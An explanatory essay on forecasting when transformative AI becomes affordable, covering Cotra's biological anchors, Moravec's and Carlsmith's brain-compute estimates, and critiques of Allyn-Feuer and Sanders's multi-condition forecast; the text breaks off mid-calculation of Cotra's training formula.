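# Estimating the compute and money needed for transformative AI, and when they will be available

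## The method and the terms it uses

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One way to predict when it will arrive is to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, forecast how much computation a single project could buy in each coming year, and find the first year in which a project could afford enough.

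The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made early forecasts of this kind by asking when computers would match the human brain in speed. The best-known modern version is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. She asked what it would take to train a transformative system.

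Forecasters class this method as an inside view, which builds a forecast from the parts and causes of the case at hand. An outside view uses base rates or past trends in similar cases. The terms come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attributed over-optimistic plans to the inside view. There are also outside-view forecasts of TAI, which don't estimate how much computation TAI needs.

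### The target and the unit

The definition of TAI specifies an effect but not how the AI produces it. Cotra told the interviewer Daniel Filan that this was deliberate, because it lets people discuss the stakes without first settling whether the AI will be one program or many, or whether it can love. She quantifies the effect as economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 32%.

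Transformative AI is defined by its effect, but the method needs a

 specific system whose training cost it can estimate. Cotra uses a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have this effect if many copies of it were put to work. Her benchmark is a virtual human who can do what a remote worker does, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She calls that target "sufficient if not quite necessary". It is close to what many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some forecasts made with this method give a date for AGI instead.

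The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine does each second. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith puts the V100, an AI chip of that period, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). At that speed, one V100 would have needed about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to train GPT-3.

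Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Running compute, also called inference compute, is the FLOP/s the finished model uses while it works. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Training takes so much compute because it consists of running the model over and over. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, went through about five million games during training, for example.

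### The comparison

The compute requirement, R(t), is the training compute that a forecaster judges sufficient for TAI with the algorithms of year t. It falls over time because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less computation, which is called a rise in algorithmic efficiency.

The method compares the compute required with the compute that is affordable. Affordable compute in year t is S(t), the most anyone will spend on one training run that year, multiplied by H(t), the FLOP that a dollar then buys. Chip prices give a rough estimate of H. A V100 cost about $10,000 and could do 10²² FLOP in three years (about 10⁸ seconds) of non-stop work. That is 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, not counting electricity or idle hours.

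TAI comes within reach when

S(t) × H(t) ≥ R(t)

and the first year in which this holds is the crossing date.

Some invented round numbers show how the date falls out. Suppose that in year 0 TAI would take 10³⁰ FLOP, that the biggest training run costs $1 million, and that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. Affordable compute is then 10²⁴ FLOP. The gap is a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Let the three quantities improve at these rates:

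| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on one run | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.26 | 0.1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.58 | 0.2 |
| All three together | 4.0 | 0.6 |

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the waiting time is the starting gap divided by the summed rates:

years to crossing = log₁₀(R₀ ÷ A₀) ÷ (s + h + a) = 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10

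Here R₀ and A₀ are the requirement and affordable compute in year 0, and s, h and a are the three yearly rates in orders of magnitude. By year 10, a run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the run uses 10²⁸ FLOP. Better algorithms have by then lowered the requirement from 10³⁰ to 10²⁸ FLOP, so the two amounts are equal, which confirms the answer.

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the crossing date by only 1 ÷ 0.6 years, or twenty months. If algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.2, the date moves by thirty months, from year 10 to year 7.5. An error in a growth rate also moves the date further when the gap is wider, because the error compounds for longer.

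The division is also unreliable when the gap is wide. For a gap of eighteen orders of magnitude it gives thirty years, by which time a single training run would cost a quadrillion dollars, several times the world's yearly output. Growth in spending has to slow long before that, so a serious projection must use growth rates that change over time.

Forecasters often do the same calculation with the requirement held fixed. They multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year to get effective compute, then estimate when it will reach the base year's requirement. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2020, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms. This method gives the same date, because it only moves the efficiency factor from one side of the inequality to the other.

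Both versions assume that a transformative model could already be trained with enough compute, and that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra also allows for breakthroughs that make training such a model feasible when it was previously impossible. A yearly percentage reduction describes these breakthroughs poorly.

Nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of ten, so forecasters usually spread their probability over a range of values. This gives a probability, for each year, that the requirement has already been met. Cotra told Filan that her range spans about 22 orders of magnitude, which would take about 37 years to cross at the invented rates above.

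### What "minimum" can mean

People often call the requirement the minimum compute for TAI, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Strictly, the minimum compute for TAI is the level below which TAI is impossible. Nobody has a good way to find that level. We cannot infer it from the brain because, as Carlsmith observes, the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way or that of current AI. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP fails to produce TAI, that is some evidence that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little with the methods used at the time, but no evidence about untried methods. Cotra assigns less probability to the low end of her range because of such failures.

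Most published estimates are of how much compute would be enough to train transformative AI. The forecaster starts from an anchor, a known quantity such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime, and argues that a training run on a related scale would suffice. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is strictly required. One convincing example shows that an amount is enough, but showing that it is required would mean ruling out every method that needs less, including those not yet invented.

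"Minimum" can also refer to the least compute needed by any of several ways to train TAI. Suppose there are two ways, each with an independent, even chance of needing less than 10³⁰ FLOP. Only one of them has to need less than that for 10³⁰ FLOP to be enough, so the chance that it is enough is 75%. Adding another way to the list can lower the estimate but never raise it. However, the list contains only ways that someone has thought of, so even the one that needs the least compute may need far more than the true minimum.

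This is why a sufficient level gives a latest date but not an earliest one. In the invented example, suppose that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough but that some undiscovered method would need only 10²⁷. The calculation gives year 10, but it does not rule out the better method, with which the gap would be three orders of magnitude and would close in year 5.

In its guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls the date for training one big model a "soft upper bound" on the date of TAI. In a later model, Epoch AI treated the compute requirement as an upper bound and shifted its distribution toward lower values to compensate.

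The bound on the latest date for TAI is soft because it holds only if compute is the last thing missing. By 2060, on Cotra's projections, a project could afford arguably the biggest training runs anyone could imagine needing. Yet in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky puts the chance of TAI at only about 50% by that year and two in three by 2100. If 2060 were a strict latest date, that first probability would be close to 100%. The remaining probability covers obstacles the model leaves out, such as tasks for which nobody can assemble the training data.

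### Why forecasters track compute

Progress in AI also depends on data, ideas and researchers. Forecasters favour compute partly because they can measure it in FLOP, whereas data and algorithms, as Epoch AI points out, lack standard units. This also makes compute convenient for lawmakers. The EU AI Act uses thresholds of training compute, which Epoch AI describes as a useful proxy for what a model can do. Compute also has a market price, so forecasters can base their estimates partly on how much money developers will be able to spend.

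There is also a historical argument for focusing on compute. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on far more compute. Epoch AI's 2022 guide reports that compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. That contrast looks weaker now. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective gives growth rates of 3.6-fold a year for compute and threefold a year for efficiency, so efficiency supplies nearly half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Compute is still easier to measure than efficiency, but a forecast based on compute alone will leave out much of that growth.

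The technical reason is that performance rises predictably with compute. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as training compute grows. Developers still rely on loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it as a common measure for comparing developers' models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan (2026), agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. But Kaplan also points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

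A scaling law relates loss to compute, so it doesn't by itself predict how fast loss will fall over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026 their loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. This acceleration is consistent with a smooth scaling law if compute or algorithmic efficiency began to grow faster. But a forecast that extended the earlier yearly trend in loss would have been badly wrong.

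A FLOP count leaves out much, even about the hardware. A computer also needs memory, and it has to move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step because he couldn't store 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths.

The method also leaves out other work needed to build TAI. Karnofsky lists hiring researchers, running experiments and, perhaps most important, finding a way to give an AI a huge number of tries at a task such as scientific research. He also doubts that there will be one giant training run, and thinks TAI is more likely to emerge from a combination of systems that began as narrow commercial products.

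A computer as fast as a brain is useless without the right program, which may be very hard to write. Estimates of training compute account for part of that difficulty because, as Carlsmith explains, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated only the hardware needed to match a brain, so they had to argue separately that the software would follow.

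## Estimates from the cost of running a brain-sized computation

The human brain can do everything a remote worker does, so forecasters have used it to judge how fast a computer would have to be to do the same. They estimate how many operations per second would match the brain, then work out when a computer that fast will be cheap, or what it costs per hour. This method estimates running compute, whereas the crossing date depends on training compute. Estimates for the brain range from about 10¹² to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would cost from a third of a cent to $3 million an hour at recent rental prices for AI chips.

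### Moravec's scaling from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs could already do something like its job. He took that job to be detecting edges and motion. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries signals about one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to make one comparable detection. To match the retina, a computer therefore needs

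1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that ratio and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its work would have taken an ordinary computer about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because he had no separate evidence for that fraction. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have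 long had about one megabyte for every million instructions per second, and the brain estimates fit that ratio exactly. But the ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient, and it is hard to see why it should apply to neurons.

The most doubtful step is scaling up by volume. By Moravec's numbers, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons would cut his answer to 10¹² instructions per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, considers scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and finds ratios from 10³ to 10⁶. With Moravec's retina figure, these give 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second for the brain. Carlsmith also objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going and adapt to changes in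 light.

Moravec argued that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, so he used that price to estimate when they would arrive. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use such an expensive machine to do what any person can do.

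A rough version of Moravec's extrapolation starts from the 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second available to a typical AI program in 1998. Reaching 10¹⁴ requires a 200,000-fold improvement, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2024 at the 1980s doubling time of eighteen months, or until about 2016 at the twelve months he saw in the late 1990s. He predicted that the hardware would appear in the 2020s and reach home computers before 2030.

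Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2020 the V100 chip reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at ten times his target price, and even if performance per dollar doubled only every two years, the tenfold gap would close by 2027. (An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters at this precision.) He was wrong about who would pay for supercomputers. AI developers have been willing to use them because one training run produces a model they can copy for millions of users.

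Moravec also had to explain why the programs would arrive along with the hardware when AI had achieved so little in fifty years. He argued that AI researchers had gone thirty of those years without better computers. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI funding shrank, researchers bought ever cheaper machines, and their programs still ran at about a million instructions per second. After 1990 their computing power doubled yearly, and results followed. For instance, programs for reading printed text had relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters, but with ten times the computing power they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, which Carlsmith quotes, Moravec wrote, "I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

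Ray Kurzweil's variant, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, used a higher figure of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He devoted a chapter to the software and expected much of it to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts on how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do. His figures estimate what would be enough, not the minimum needed, and they do not assume that the brain performs anything like a FLOP. He does not claim that any of them "equals" the brain, and he compares looking for such a figure to asking how many bricks equal a steel bridge.

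| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's retina figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image recognition in the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Traffic between brain cells | From 10¹⁴ or less up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

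Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, in which he estimates the computation needed to model how brain cells signal to one another. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes that a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which is less often than many earlier estimates assumed. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes therefore arrive at synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to calculate the effect of each spike on the neuron that receives it:

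low end: 10¹³ spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high end: 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A model must also compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of the 10¹¹ neurons, which again gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits within this range too, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. The brain also has other kinds of signalling, including chemical signals that spread more widely. Carlsmith doesn't deny that they matter, but he doubts they would add much to the total because they tend to be slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

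Both ends of the range are open to challenge. Beniaguev and colleagues' very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron could imply that the whole brain needs about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The requirement could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. The brain also had to fit inside a skull, run on little energy and use slow parts, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

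Moravec's functional method is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can do, then scale up the compute it needs to the whole brain. Carlsmith updates it with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match them. In his middle case, he supposes that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that it uses 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Dividing gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls his inputs to this estimate "very made-up", but the method does at least suggest that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

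The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If one FLOP erases about eight bits, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If it multiplied numbers the way current chips do, it could do only about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. These bounds aren't firm, because the brain need not work as a digital computer does, and in theory a computation can be arbitrarily complicated while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed them, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that the brain operates far below them.

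He treats the communication method only briefly. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100, which suggests that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would be enough. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared the brain's internal traffic with that of eight supercomputers. It assumed that the brain has the same ratio of computation to traffic as those machines and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

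Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. His subjective probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed is under 10%. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### The $25 hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, reach a much higher figure. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest on the future of AI. Their target is "transformative AGI", which can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. This is stricter than TAI, since an AI could transform the economy while being unable to do many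 jobs.

They estimate the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of FLOP allowed for each spike that arrives at a synapse. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100, while they allow one million to ten million.

Chip rental prices show how much depends on this. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. Rental prices vary by provider and month, so this section uses a round figure of $3 an hour.

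| Estimate for the brain | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | $3 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | $300 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | $300,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1,000,000 | $3 million |

Chips rarely reach their rated speed. If they run at a third of it, every price triples, but the price in the first row is still only $9 an hour. So on Carlsmith's central figure, brain-sized computation already costs less than $25 an hour. The price would have to fall 12,000-fold for 10²⁰ FLOP/s to cost $25 an hour, and 120,000-fold for 10²¹ FLOP/s.

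Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise say that hardware and software together must improve by at least five orders of magnitude. They give this a 16% chance by 2043, their lowest probability. That seems too low even if their figure for the brain is right. Improving by five orders of magnitude over the twenty years from 2023 requires a 1.8-fold improvement each year. Astral Codex Ten estimates that algorithmic efficiency alone improves threefold a year, although that estimate is for the cost of training a model, and the cost of running one may not fall as fast.

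In a comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Christiano disputed the brain figure. He argued that if every spike were worth millions of FLOP, matching human vision should take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used, yet programs already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Robots with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons could walk and grasp about as well as insects, though by this measure they should have been worse than a worm. He also calculated that, by the same measure, GPT-3 should behave like a brain of about 1,000 neurons.

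Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer did not believe this about GPT-3, and did not think that AI had to simulate neurons precisely. They expected AI to outdo the brain at more and more tasks, but thought the first AGIs would be expensive and uneven. This position is reasonable, but it weakens the case for the 16%. If programs can do a task with far less computation than the brain seems to use, an estimate for the brain is a poor guide to what the task will cost.

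### Ten conditions multiplied together

The running cost is one of ten conditions in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper. They estimate the chance that each will be met by 2043, assuming the earlier ones are met.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
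| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Readers objected at once that the conditions are not independent. Cheaper computation, for instance, tends to go with a huge expansion in chip production. Multiplying separate probabilities is a mistake in such a case, because the chance of both events is higher than the product suggests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that the steps are "massively correlated" and reply that they have allowed for it. The rule for two linked events is

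P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and it holds however strong the link is. Their 46% for chips and power is the chance in a world that already has the algorithms, the fast learning, the low running costs and the robots. Without those, they say, their figure would be "much, much lower".

The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about whether each probability really is conditional on the earlier steps. One commenter pointed to the 30% risk that a war derails progress, most obviously a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where much of the world's chip-making is concentrated. That step assumes the world has already massively expanded chip production, and a larger industry would probably depend less on Taiwan, so a figure that might be fair for today's industry could be too high. The reply conceded that the war estimate might be too closely tied to today's distribution of factories.

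The same commenter noticed that the list contains only disasters. Extreme events could also speed progress up, and the commenter supposed three of them, each with a 5% chance of putting a world that was behind schedule back on course. The first five conditions multiply to about 1%, and the chance of avoiding all the derailments is 38%. The chance of at least one helpful shock is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The total is then

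(0.99 × 14%) + (0.01 × 38%) ≈ 14%

which is more than thirty times the paper's answer. The 5% is invented, and a world that is decades behind would take a great deal of rescuing. Still, with 1% for each shock the total would be about 3%, several times the original figure. When a forecast is as low as 0.4%, even a small chance of some other route can dominate it.

Christiano similarly objected that the conditions can make up for one another. An algorithm much better than the brain's would lower running costs without better chips, and very cheap chips would make up for an inefficient algorithm. He said the paper's approach was like estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average. Sanders again answered that the probabilities are conditional, but conditioning does not account for routes that the list leaves out. Christiano's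 main example was AI that automates research and development before it can do physical work, and then speeds up everything else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages. A commenter defended the technique, replying that Yudkowsky had only two examples and that businesses routinely use it to predict how many potential customers will buy. Those businesses can check each step against thousands of past customers, but forecasters have no comparable record for the invention of AGI.

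As of December 2026, a 60% chance of having the algorithms by 2043 looks too low, although AI still falls well short of doing nearly all human work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a human professional on 41% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance work. The best score a year earlier was 2.5%.

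The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network at a median cost of $168. At $3 for an hour of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, $168 buys 56 hours at that speed, or two seconds at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the paper's figure for the brain. AI therefore does not need that much computing power, at least for this kind of skilled work.

The evidence is thinner for physical work. Sanders argued for the second condition by saying that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, could learn quickly because a computer can cheaply simulate the game and score the result. Code and mathematics are similar, and reinforcement learning has worked well there. Driving is different because simulations are imperfect and real mistakes are expensive. Sanders also could not imagine how an AI would learn to teach children to swim by trial and error. Robots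 remain unreliable too. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

If the first three conditions were certain to be met, the paper's estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 10%. The remaining conditions, on robots, factories and derailments, keep it from going higher, but they matter much more for replacing nearly all human labour than for training one transformative model.

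### Why running a brain is not enough

In 2020, a V100 provided 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so an hour of computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s required about $3.60 worth of hardware. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the hardware to run a virtual worker was affordable by then, but no one had trained the model.

Training means running the model over and over, so as a first approximation,

training compute = running compute × total running time during training

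The running time is the total across all copies running in parallel, so it can be far longer than the project itself, possibly centuries.

Moravec understood this and expected computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning once and copy the result into every robot. He never worked out the training requirement his figures imply. A factory computer of that size would do 10¹⁷ instructions per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year, roughly ten times the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3. But he dated the arrival of humanlike robots by the price of the computer inside the robot, and did not calculate whether a factory computer 1,000 times as powerful would be enough.

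Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention a range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ operations for training an early AGI. Even the low end would take a machine running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s about 950 years, and would cost $3 trillion at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. So a fall in running costs to $25 an hour would not by itself make such a model affordable to train. The range spans five orders of magnitude, which also shows that estimating the compute needed to run an AGI does little to narrow down the compute needed to train it.

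More compute alone may not be enough. A self-driving car needs experience of real roads, so companies have spent billions on test fleets and human supervisors instead of just buying more chips. Nobody can be sure in advance which abilities a given kind of training will produce, a question Carlsmith calls "knotty" and leaves open.

Hardware that can train a model can usually run many copies of it. A computer that performed 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP in a year could afterwards run about 950 copies at 10²⁰ FLOP/s each. The first project able to afford the training could therefore put hundreds of copies to work as soon as the training ended, so the date when transformative AI becomes affordable depends on the training cost. Carlsmith's figure still matters for that date, because Cotra used it to estimate how large a transformative model would be.

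## Cotra's 2020 estimate of the compute needed for training

Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run a brain. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model, which also depends on how much training a brain-like system requires. Because there is more than one way to estimate that, she used six different anchors, which gave median estimates from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She then assigned each anchor a probability and combined the estimates into one distribution with a median of around 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly a trillion times the compute used to train GPT-3.

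Cotra estimates all six requirements for the algorithms of 2020, including any method that researchers could have designed in about two to five years. Cotra also assumes that developers have whatever data and training environments they need.

### A neural network as big as a brain

Cotra puts most of her probability on training a neural network, as AI developers already do, but a far larger one. This approach has three versions, called the neural network anchors, which differ in how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. All three require estimates of the network's size, measured by the compute needed to run it and its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

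Cotra estimates that running a transformative model would take 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. She explained the factor of ten to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For example, a camera is bulkier than an eye, costs more to make and resolves less detail. (Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves, but they are much more expensive to produce.) Cotra put the usual gap at about two orders of magnitude, but thought a transformative model might need one order of magnitude less because it doesn't have to do everything a brain does.

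The factor of ten, a penalty for poor engineering, is a guess meant to adjust the size of the network for how good the methods of 2020 were. Brains did as much computation in 1960 as they do now, so an estimate based on the brain alone would be the same in any year, as if algorithms had never improved. Cotra admits that she can't distinguish a penalty of one order of magnitude from half an order of magnitude with her evidence. She therefore made her distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference.

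Cotra estimates the number of parameters from how much computation existing networks do per parameter. A forward pass is one run through the network, for example to produce a word, and typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. Cotra expects that 0.1 to 10 passes a second would be enough. People speak about 2.5 words a second, and fighter pilots react in about a tenth of a second, so a model that took one action per pass would need ten passes a second to match the pilots. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters.

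Developers would prefer the low end, because a network with fewer parameters needs less data. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second:

10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters

This is close to the number of synapses in a brain, and nearly two thousand times the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3.

### The training formula

Cotra estimates training compute with

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

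F is the FLOP the model does per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the example that people read three or four words a second, so a language model that reads 4,000 words in one second of clock time processes about a thousand subjective seconds' worth of data. Running the model on a faster computer therefore doesn't change F.

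H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback at once. A model that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft may get feedback only at the end, when it wins or loses. A student can spend an hour on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answer. Cotra's most extreme example is evolution, where an animal lives for years before the one result that matters, whether it reproduced.

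A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If an image classifier gets feedback on only one in ten of its answers, it needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. Making coffee gives clear feedback, but someone has to fill the pot and wait for it to boil before pouring a cup. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as the ones researchers had already studied, but not that their horizons would be about as long, since horizons had already grown from about seven seconds for Atari games in 2015 to several minutes for strategy games by 2020.

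K × P^α is the number of data points, meaning pieces of feedback, that a network with P parameters needs. Cotra's central value for α is 0.8, and in a worked example she uses 1,700 for K. With these values, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. The relationship comes mainly from a 2020 study of language models by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, whose largest model had a billion parameters. GPT-3 extended the trend to 175 billion, but the jump to 3 × 10¹⁴ is still enormous. (DeepMind's Chinchilla result of 2022 later changed the estimate of how much data each parameter needs.)

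Running compute raises training compute both directly and through data, because a model that does more computation also tends to have more parameters, and so needs more data. If the parameter count P is proportional to running compute F, training compute rises as F^1.8, and a tenfold error in the brain figure becomes a 63-fold error in the training requirement. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which becomes about seven in the training estimate.

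Cotra divides the possible horizons into three ranges, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and spreads her probability evenly across each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Horizon | Range, in subjective time | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year |

(Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours. That must be a slip, since neither the middle of one year nor the span of three orders of magnitude would then be right, and Epoch AI also starts it at a million seconds, or 12 days.)

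The central values give the number of data points:

K × P^α = 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴

That is about two for each parameter. For the middle of the short range, 32 seconds, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

and for the middle of the long range, one year or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds,

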